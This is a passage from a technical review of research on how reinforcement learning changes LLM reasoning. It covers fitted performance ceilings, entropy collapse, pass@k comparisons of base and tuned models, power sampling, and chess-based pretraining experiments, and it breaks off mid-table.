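Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, are more sceptical about fitted asymptotes. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They then fitted both the sigmoid and a log-linear law to the first 200 steps of each run. Under the log-linear law, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, so the score never levels off.

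The sigmoid and the log-linear law matched the data about equally well within the fitted range. Across five benchmarks in each of the two runs, the shares of variation they explained differed by at most four percentage points, and the log-linear law did better in three of the ten cases. The researchers then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the mixed run flattened and mostly followed the sigmoid.

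The fitted asymptotes were also unstable. Cheng and colleagues measured compute both in GPU-hours and in training steps, and the choice sometimes mattered:

| Training problems and benchmark | Score at step 200 | Asymptote, using GPU-hours | Asymptote, using steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics; MATH500 | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics; AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Mixed; MATH500 | 88.3% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
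| Mixed; AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Mixed; LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

On LiveCodeBench, the estimated room for improvement shrinks from about 12 points to about 1 when the horizontal axis changes. On AIME 2024, one asymptote for the mixed run is below a score the model had already reached. The researchers conclude that the fitted values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

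The two studies are compatible. A short stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight, and Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model in which training shifts probability among a fixed list of reasoning strategies. In that model, the error of both formulas shrinks with the square of the range covered. Khatri and colleagues could locate a plateau because their runs had nearly reached it. They also measured success on held-out problems from the training collection, which gives smoother curves than separate benchmarks.

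Even if the asymptote is reliable, the base model can improve well beyond it. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 40,000 worked solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. The fine-tuned model scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, far above the asymptote of 36% to 38% for reinforcement learning on mathematics. The worked solutions brought in skill from a stronger model, so the two methods did not have equal information.

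### Transfer to other domains

If a model levels off on its training domain, it may still be getting better or worse elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues trained a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same mathematics problems. The scores before and after reinforcement learning, in percent, included:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
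| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. Some of the losses had little to do with reasoning. In one tool-use example, the tuned Qwen model made the correct call but then invented further exchanges and repeated the call, so the benchmark marked it wrong.

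These results partly support Ord's expectation that gains from reinforcement learning carry over poorly. Qwen improved at planning without training on it, but Gemma's results could not have been predicted from Qwen's. Supervised fine-tuning on the mathematics solutions did more damage, making Gemma worse on all 14 of the other benchmarks and Qwen worse on ten of them.

### Entropy collapse

A run can also level off because the model's answers have become too similar. The usual measure of variety is entropy, which for a single token choice is

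H = −Σ p · log p

where the sum runs over the possible tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. The exponential of H is roughly the number of options that the model is effectively choosing among, which is 2 in the first case and 1.06 in the second.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without any measure to preserve entropy. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps used up 73% of the entropy that the models lost and brought 76% of the gain in performance. The next 600 steps brought most of the rest. Performance R and average entropy H followed

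R = −a · exp(H) + b

with constants a and b for each model and set of training problems. When the entropy is gone, exp(H) is 1, so the predicted ceiling is b − a. At any earlier point, the remaining gain is a · (exp(H) − 1). A model whose entropy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 has therefore used up 84% of the gain it had left.

For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and used it to predict performance over the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point. However, the formula predicts performance from entropy, not time, so it gives a ceiling in advance only if entropy falls to zero.

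Why does entropy fall? The effect of rewarding a token depends on how likely it already was. With two options, raising a token from 90% to 95% cuts the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20, while raising the other one from 10% to 20% increases it to 0.50. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a simplified model, the change in entropy at each step is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π, π · advantage)

where η is the learning rate and π is the probability of a choice. Entropy falls when likely choices tend to have high advantages. That was the case throughout their test run, presumably because a competent model's likely choices are more often right. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise traces the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages.

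*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the result as a feedback loop in which a model with less variety finds fewer new solutions, so training reinforces an even narrower set. Group-based training can also lose its signal. If all eight answers to a problem are nearly identical, they will usually be all right or all wrong, and the group gives no signal even if the problem is moderately difficult.

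Developers have tried several remedies for entropy collapse. The simplest is to sample at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that this only delays the collapse. Another is to loosen the clipping rule, which limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. If the limit on increases is 20%, a token at 80% can reach 96%, but a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. "Clip-higher" raises this limit, typically to 28%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that clipping affects entropy even when the rewards are random, so some of the collapse comes from the algorithm rather than from what the model learns about the problems.

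Cui and colleagues instead restrained the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update. KL-Cov penalises changes to them, and according to *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) a typical setting covers only 0.02% of tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, gives their average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

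| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov raised the larger model's score by 6.4 points with the same base model and training problems. Cui and colleagues therefore say the ceiling in their formula is not an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning. The formula's coefficients, a and b, had hardly changed among three standard algorithms they tested, but none of those algorithms was designed to preserve entropy.

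Later results suggest that entropy is not the whole explanation. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, runs with small and large batches lost entropy at almost the same rate per step, yet the large batches gave much better results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods and found that their final scores did not follow their entropy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with one method lost almost all its entropy early on and still solved 71.0% of MATH500. In a long run with Clip-Cov, the MATH500 score of a model of the same size fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. Nearly every attempt then failed, so most updates contained no signal that could have helped the model recover.

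### Training on a single problem

A training set of one problem can produce large gains, though it should be exhausted almost at once if solved problems give no signal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and had the model write eight answers to each copy. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included the geometry problem. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the full set.

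The model was solving its one training problem almost every time before step 100, but its average test score rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Overfitting appeared only after about 1,800 steps, when the model's answers to the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct working, while its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

To find the cause of the continued improvement, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the training objective one at a time, using an algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. The reward-driven part alone raised the MATH500 score to 71.8%. Weight decay made no significant difference, which is evidence against "grokking", a delayed improvement on test data that depends heavily on such settings. An entropy bonus helped, and the full objective reached 74.8%. Without the bonus, scores improved little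 after step 150, soon after the model had mastered the problem. The researchers therefore attribute the continued improvement to reward-driven updates combined with exploration.

That explanation fits the arithmetic. A model that solves a problem 99.9% of the time still fails about once in the 1,024 attempts made at each step, so a weak training signal remains as long as the answers stay varied.

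Much of the gain was probably sharpening. The entropy bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps, almost three quarters of the gain from training on the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues found that much of the improvement, with both the full set and some single problems, came from correcting the format of the model's answers. The score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on the sail problem, rose only from 40.8% to 45.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was already in the base model.

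Solving the training set is therefore a poor sign that a model has reached its limit, and test scores can stall while training success is still rising. When Wang and colleagues trained on all 1,209 problems, test scores stopped improving significantly after about step 1,000, although success on the training problems had not levelled off by step 2,000.

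## Whether tuned models solve problems their base models cannot

A training curve that levels off doesn't show whether the tuned model can solve problems its base model could not. To find out, researchers have both models attempt each problem many times and count the problems each solves at least once. If the base model, given enough tries, solves every problem the tuned model solves, then tuning made correct answers more frequent but did not enable the model to solve any new problems.

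### How the curves cross

The comparison plots pass@k against k for both models. The standard estimator averages over every possible group of k sampled answers, which makes it unbiased (right on average) and less noisy than an estimate from a single group. When k equals the number of answers sampled, only one group is possible, so the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1, and the curve is noisiest there.

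A base model can solve fewer problems than its tuned version when each gets one try per problem, but more when each gets many. For example, on a test of two problems, the base model might solve the first on 10% of tries and the second on 1%. Tuning could raise the first figure to 90% but lower the second to zero.

| Tries per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 32% | 50% |
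| 18 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The curves cross at 18 tries because tuning lost a rare solution. On a longer test, a crossing shows that tuning lost more solutions than it gained, though it may still have gained some.

### Where base models overtake

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that tuned models led on the first try but their base models overtook them given enough tries, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that another group had tuned with GRPO. They used six benchmarks and allowed up to 128 or 1,024 tries per problem. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model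 was about nine points ahead of its tuned version at 128 tries.

The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The tuned version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On part of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, a tuned model solved one problem that its base model did not, but failed on four that its base model solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed its scores on 821 held-out mathematics problems:

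| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

One exception to this pattern was a model trained with another algorithm, Reinforce++, which was still about half a point ahead of the base model at 256 tries on all three problem sets, though a lead that small could be chance. Loss of variety was only part of the reason tuned models fell behind. When the researchers raised a tuned model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, it still fell behind with many tries.

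Yue and colleagues then checked whether the tuned model's answers were already likely under the base model. For two AIME problems, they collected 16 answers from each model and measured the base model's perplexity on them. The tuned model's answers had about the same perplexity as the answers the base model was most likely to write. They conclude that the base model already contained these reasoning paths.

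Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so a rare but decisive step can have little effect on it. If the base model gave one crucial token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in 10,000, that token would raise the answer's perplexity by less than 1%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a more direct test. It identified 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries.

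### Solutions gained and lost

The best-known evidence that tuning can expand a model's abilities comes from ProRL, NVIDIA's study of prolonged reinforcement learning. Its researchers argued in 2025 that tuning fails to do so mainly in specialised fields that pretraining already covered well, and that it can expand abilities substantially elsewhere. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They loosened the clipping rule and periodically replaced the reference copy of the model used for the KL penalty, to keep the model exploring. According to Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the second version trained for 3,000 steps on data that included physics. The longest run that Yue and colleagues trained themselves lasted 450 steps.

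Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, put ProRL and other tuned models through a larger repeated-sampling test. Four of the team had also worked on ProRL. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 tries on mathematics problems and between 1,024 and 16,384 on most others, and recorded which problems each model solved at least once:

| Tuned model | Solved by both | Gained by tuning | Lost by tuning |
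|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL version 1, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL version 2, 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes are luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 4,096 tries on average will miss it in 37% of tests with 4,096 tries. But luck adds about equally to losses and gains, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains, though it could explain 23 against 16.

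ProRL's gains support part of its researchers' case. Of the 48 problems that version 2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. On a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, a box-moving task and a graph-colouring task, version 1 stayed ahead of its base model up to the largest number of tries. On a harder graph-colouring task, tuning raised the single-try score from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% at 2,048 tries. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% on one try and its base model 4%, but at 1,024 tries the base model was ahead, with 40% to ProRL's 30%.

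Supervised fine-tuning did better on coverage than reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with each method and gave each version 256 tries on olympiad problems. Compared with the base model, the supervised version gained 49 problems and lost 25, while the reinforcement learning version gained 25 and lost 61. Losses can also grow during training. In a run that started from the same distilled model as ProRL, losses on the olympiad problems rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while gains fell from 13 to 5.

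### Problems chosen to defeat the base model

Given 1,024 tries, many base models solve nearly every problem in the usual mathematics benchmarks, which leaves few new problems for a tuned model to solve. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues built a benchmark to provide more in *MATH-Beyond* (2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. They began with 53,682 competition problems and removed those whose answers a program could not check reliably. From the rest, they kept only problems that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model failed 16 times, then took a random sample. To remove problems with wrong listed answers, they required a stronger model, o4-mini or GPT-5 mini, to reproduce each answer. Finally, they gave a range of open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, 1,024 tries at each remaining problem.

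This left 181 problems that at least one model failed, including 41 that defeated every base model. The problems are ordinary school competition mathematics, with a median difficulty for humans of about 4 out of 10. Each tuned model then had 1,024 tries at the problems its own base model had failed:

| Tuned model | Method | Failed by base model | Solved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
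| ProRL version 1, 1.5 billion | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| ProRL version 2, 1.5 billion | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) |

Even the small gains may overstate what reinforcement learning added. If a base model averages one success in 1,024 tries on a problem, it has a 37% chance of failing all 1,024 tries in the first round, which puts the problem in its test set. It would then have a 63% chance of solving it in a second round of the same length, without any tuning. The benchmark also can't measure losses, because each base model is tested only on problems it failed in the first round. In Wu and colleagues' wider test, Skywork-OR1 lost the ability to solve more than three problems for each one it gained, although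 its results on this benchmark look promising.

The distilled models show that networks of this size can learn to solve most of these problems. The training set-ups differed too much for a strict comparison, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning fell short because it didn't find the right solutions to reinforce. Mayilvahanan and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and note that Skywork-OR1's training used a higher temperature and actively controlled entropy.

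### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All these tests give a model credit for a correct final answer, even if its reasoning is wrong. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the correct answer at least once in 1,024 tries. If base models benefit more from lucky guesses than tuned models do, their lead at large k could come from guessing rather than from an ability to solve more problems.

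Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a try as successful only if both the answer and the written reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version tuned by DAPO, a relative of GRPO, and had an 8-billion-parameter model check each solution several times. The base model caught up as usual when only final answers counted. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the tuned model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 tries. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems came out after the base model's training data ended.

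Rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning because sound reasoning is more likely to produce them. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and that 20% of a model's attempts are sound. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts average 0.9 and flawed ones 0.1, so training favours sound reasoning without checking it. Training also rewards flawed attempts that happen to reach the right answer. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet many of its solutions still contained errors.

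Their result is evidence of real improvement, but the models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the tuned model showed no improvement on Minerva. The checking may also have favoured the tuned model's style, because the checking model had to assess completeness as well as accuracy, and a base model's solutions may skip steps without being wrong. Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand and found less difference between the models. Among the AIME problems that their base model rarely solved, five of the six they could judge had at least one sound solution, compared with four of six for the tuned model. Luck also can't easily explain the crossings in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

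Token limits can also confuse the comparison, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Yang compared 20 tuned models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the reasoning models they were trained from. The study divides each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and reach. Reach counts the tuned model's successes on problems where the base model finished all eight tries and got every one wrong, minus the base model's successes on problems where the tuned model did the same. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in score.

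Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the tuned model had solved. The base model got 56 more tries at each of 121 of them and solved 87. For most of the others, the result could not be repeated or the answers differed only in form. Only five of the 144 held up as problems where the base model's answers were wrong in substance, and ProRL's second version accounted for two of them.

Reach is a strict measure because it excludes any problem on which the base model left even one try unfinished. If it included the problems of this kind that the base model never solved, ProRL version 2's reach at its 8,000-token training limit would be 6.7 points. Yang treats tuned models' gains on such problems as changes in behaviour. But even with 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of those the tuned models had solved, so some may have been beyond the base models' ability.

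### When reliability amounts to a new ability

Even if tuning doesn't enable a model to solve new problems, making it much more reliable can matter as much as giving it a new skill. Someone who samples 1,024 answers has to recognise the right one, and a student with a homework problem or a company with a legal question usually can't. A model that succeeds once in a million tries is therefore useless to them, whatever its pass@k at k = 1,000,000.

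The difference grows with the length of the task, as in the earlier example of a problem with 20 steps. If a job required solving ten of the harder graph-colouring puzzles in a row, with independent chances of success, ProRL's scores imply that the base model would finish it about once in 1.6 billion tries and the tuned model 66% of the time. A repeated-sampling test on single puzzles would show no new ability, since both models solve them all with enough tries.

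*Select and Improve* (2026) first used supervised fine-tuning to teach models one reasoning strategy, working either forwards or backwards, on problems with two to five steps. Reinforcement learning then extended their roughly 80% accuracy to problems with six to nine steps. After that, accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forward models and 50% for the backward ones. A model fine-tuned on examples of both strategies kept improving, because reinforcement learning could teach it which one suited each problem.

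### Sampling in place of training

If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model, a better way of sampling should produce a similar gain without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power and rescales the results. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

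Lowering the temperature sharpens each token choice separately, while power sampling sharpens the distribution over complete answers, so the two can favour different openings. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with an overall probability of 40%, and another leads to three answers with 20% each. At a power of 2, sharpening the first choice alone gives the openings weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, which favours the second. Power sampling gives them weights of 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, which favours the first.

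A model can't calculate these weights for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their method picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the base model finds each version. It repeats this as the answer grows. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the single-answer scores were:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
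|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from GRPO, and lowering the temperature alone achieved 67%. Power sampling also kept the base model's variety, matching its pass@k at large k. This is strong evidence that much of the usual gain on this benchmark is sharpening. Power sampling used almost nine times as many tokens per answer, though *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

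The comparisons outside mathematics are weaker evidence, because GRPO had trained the models only on mathematics. With Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling scored 73.2% on HumanEval, compared with 21.3% for ordinary sampling and 13.4% after GRPO, so the mathematics training had made this model worse at programming. Power sampling also seems to help less on hard problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it with Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, where it scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling. On the 30 problems from 2025 it scored 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for always taking the most likely token. Sharpening favours the answers the base model is already most likely to give, so it can't do much for problems where those answers are wrong.

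### The crossover point as a ceiling

Some readers of Yue and colleagues' results have drawn the stronger conclusion that the tuned model's single-try score can't exceed the height at which the curves cross. A model's pass@1 can't exceed its own pass@k, and at the crossing its pass@k equals the base model's. If a lightly tuned model's curve crosses the base model's at 60%, the tuned model can't score more than 60% on one try. These readers add that the crossing seems to move little with more training or a different algorithm. If so, longer training won't lift the single-try score above 60% either, and a developer could measure the ceiling with only a short run.

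The limit on the lightly tuned model follows from simple arithmetic, but extending it to later checkpoints requires assuming that more training won't raise pass@k at the number of tries where the curves first crossed. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 on the held-out problems fell steadily, which is consistent with that assumption. But the crossing point did move on MATH500, where the tuned model led the base model at 256 tries by 97.2% to 96.2% after 150 steps and was slightly behind after 300.

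The run was also a weak test of the ceiling. On the held-out problems, the curves after 150 steps crossed somewhere below 68.3%, but probably far above the 28.3% that the model eventually scored on one try. A longer run would refute the argument if the model's single-try score ended above the height at which the curves had crossed early in training. The base model, training problems and token limit would have to stay the same, because the argument allows that changing any of them could raise the ceiling.

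ProRL's results don't settle whether tuned models can solve problems their base models cannot. On three tasks, the tuned model stayed ahead of the base model throughout the measured range, so the curves don't show a ceiling. On the harder graph-colouring task, the curves met at 100%, which is consistent with either answer. Wu and colleagues' other run, from the same distilled model, briefly looked like a counterexample on AIME 2025 when pass@256 rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, but the gain was one problem out of 30, and the score had fallen to 66.7% by step 300.

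## Experiments that control pretraining and tuning together

Few developers publish their pretraining data, so when a released model solves a problem that its base model failed, outsiders can't tell whether tuning taught it the solution or helped it recall one it had partly memorized in pretraining. Drawing more samples from the models can't settle this. The missing data also makes it hard to explain why tuning works better on some models than on others. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, point out that Qwen models respond far better to reinforcement learning than Llama models do. They cite evidence that a late stage of training on reasoning-heavy text explains much of the difference, since Llama models did about as well after similar training.

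Several groups have therefore pretrained small models themselves, on data they generated or selected. They know which skills the data contained, and they can apply the same tuning to models with different pretraining. In the synthetic tasks, a program can also check every step of an answer. The drawback is that none of the models they pretrained has more than about 4 billion parameters.

### Chess from the first game to the last puzzle

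Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reproduced the whole training pipeline in chess. They wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. They then pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. The games contained 54 billion tokens. The researchers removed every game that included a position from the puzzles used later, so no model could have memorised an answer.

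The researchers next did supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 puzzles. Each example listed several possible continuations of the game, as a chain of thought written in moves instead of words, and then gave the best one. The last stage was GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if the model found every move of the solution. The researchers ran GRPO from 36 starting points, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters that had been pretrained for different lengths of time.

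One formula describes the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the single-try success rate on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, and L is the pretraining loss. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute, 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The first term is the success rate a model reaches when C_RL equals C_ref. The second term is the change in that rate when C_RL is above or below C_ref, so g is the gain from a tenfold increase in C_RL.

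The first term depends on the base model only through its loss. With the published constants, f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 · exp(−12.85 · L), which gives a success rate of 14% at a loss of 0.55, 24% at 0.50 and 43% at 0.45. Differences between base models persisted after long tuning. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the models' scores was 0.99 in absolute value after a lot of reinforcement learning and 0.93 after a little.

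Better-pretrained models started higher and also had a larger slope g, so they improved faster with reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues refitted the formula four times, leaving out a different model size each time. Across these fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

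The formula predicted a left-out run to within about 2 percentage points. When the researchers left out every run of the largest model, the typical error grew to about 5 points, which is a reason not to use the formula for much larger models. Like the log-linear law that Cheng and colleagues tested, the formula has no ceiling on gains from reinforcement learning. The researchers chose this form because most of their runs stopped well before the plateau of Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve, and they do not take it as evidence that gains continue forever.

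### Ceilings that follow pretraining loss

Only the 20-million-parameter runs lasted long enough to approach a plateau. Fitting an S-shaped curve to each of these ten runs gave ceilings between 0.12 and 0.47, and a linear function of pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation in the ceilings.

This is probably the most direct evidence that pretraining limits later reinforcement learning. The ten models had the same architecture, tuning puzzles and recipe, but differed in how long they had pretrained. The best had a ceiling of 0.47 and the worst 0.12, so the network's capacity can't explain the worst model's low ceiling. But the ceilings are extrapolated, and all ten models were very small. The rank correlation between ceiling and loss was also only 0.73 in magnitude, so loss separated strong models from weak ones better than it ordered models of similar quality. Repeating the measurement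 with larger models would take roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning per run.

In the same study, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning, with the rest going to pretraining, rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew for the 20-million-parameter model. With a small budget, stopping pretraining early to leave more compute for reinforcement learning gave worse results, because the weaker starting point outweighed the gains from extra tuning. With a large budget, further pretraining brought smaller and smaller gains. For larger models, the fitted formula puts the best share for reinforcement learning at about 20% for 50 million parameters and 28% for 680 million, though nearby splits do almost as well. A developer with more compute should therefore use more on both stages and give tuning a larger share.

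That advice applies to single-try scores. Pass@16 rose with reinforcement learning in the smallest model, but in the larger ones it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same compute for tuning did, which agrees with what Yue and colleagues found in released models.

### What training did to individual moves

Chess makes it easier to study why pass@16 hardly changed, because each position has a limited number of legal moves and the probability of each can be measured. Shen and colleagues sampled 128 chains of thought per puzzle from a 50-million-parameter model and compared the probability of every legal move before and after reinforcement learning.

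If training only sharpened the model, raising all the old probabilities to some common power should reproduce the new ones. After 750 steps, the best-fitting power was 1.35, so there was some sharpening on average. But raising the old probabilities to that power removed only 17% of the difference between them and the new ones.

On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of a correct move that was already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it became more common for a correct move with a probability below 5% to rise into the top three, or for the correct move to stay outside the top three while the most likely wrong move became even more likely. One hard puzzle showed both tendencies. The pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move, and the right move was still rare after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning made the right move the most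 likely one, but a different wrong move also kept a substantial share of the probability. Gains on some puzzles and losses on others can easily leave pass@16 unchanged.

Repeated sampling could already find a correct move with a probability of a few percent. But a solution's probability is the product of the probabilities of its moves, as in the earlier 20-step problem, so making several uncommon moves more likely at once can make a whole solution practical to find even though no single move in it is new. Longer lines remained a weakness. The chains of thought came to cover more alternatives at each position but did not extend further ahead.

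To test whether the pattern holds outside chess, the researchers pretrained one language model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints, fine-tuned each on worked solutions and then ran GRPO on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again reached higher scores, and those with more pretraining improved faster. The experiment used only one model size, so it did not test the effect of parameter count.

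### Combining skills the model already has

The chess corpus contains millions of human ideas, so researchers can't use it to test whether tuning creates a skill that pretraining never included. They need a task for which they have deliberately withheld something from pretraining.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented functions that transform strings of text. The model first learned to compute f(x) and g(x) separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations then taught it to compute combinations it had not seen, such as g(f(x)), including some of more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different kind of task, provided that the model already knew that task's individual operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains.

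*Select and Improve* tested reinforcement learning on problems that chained together several small calculations, each using the answer to the one before. When supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, the model learned to solve chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement when fine-tuning had included only the separate calculations, even though the model could do each calculation on its own.

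*Primitives and Paths* proposes reconciling the two results by measuring two properties of a base model before tuning. One is whether the model ever produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. The other is its success rate on the hardest single step when a prompt tells it which step to do. If the model does well on both, reinforcement learning should mainly make it more reliable at producing solutions it can already find. A model that can do every step but never completes a solution has trouble combining the steps, and one that can't do the steps needs to learn them first.

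The paper tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly, then saw 0, 100 or 300 examples of problems that mixed them. Each model then had the same reinforcement learning. The results before and after it, on 150 new problems with two to four operations, were:

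| Model | Mixed examples | Correct on one try | Solved within 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
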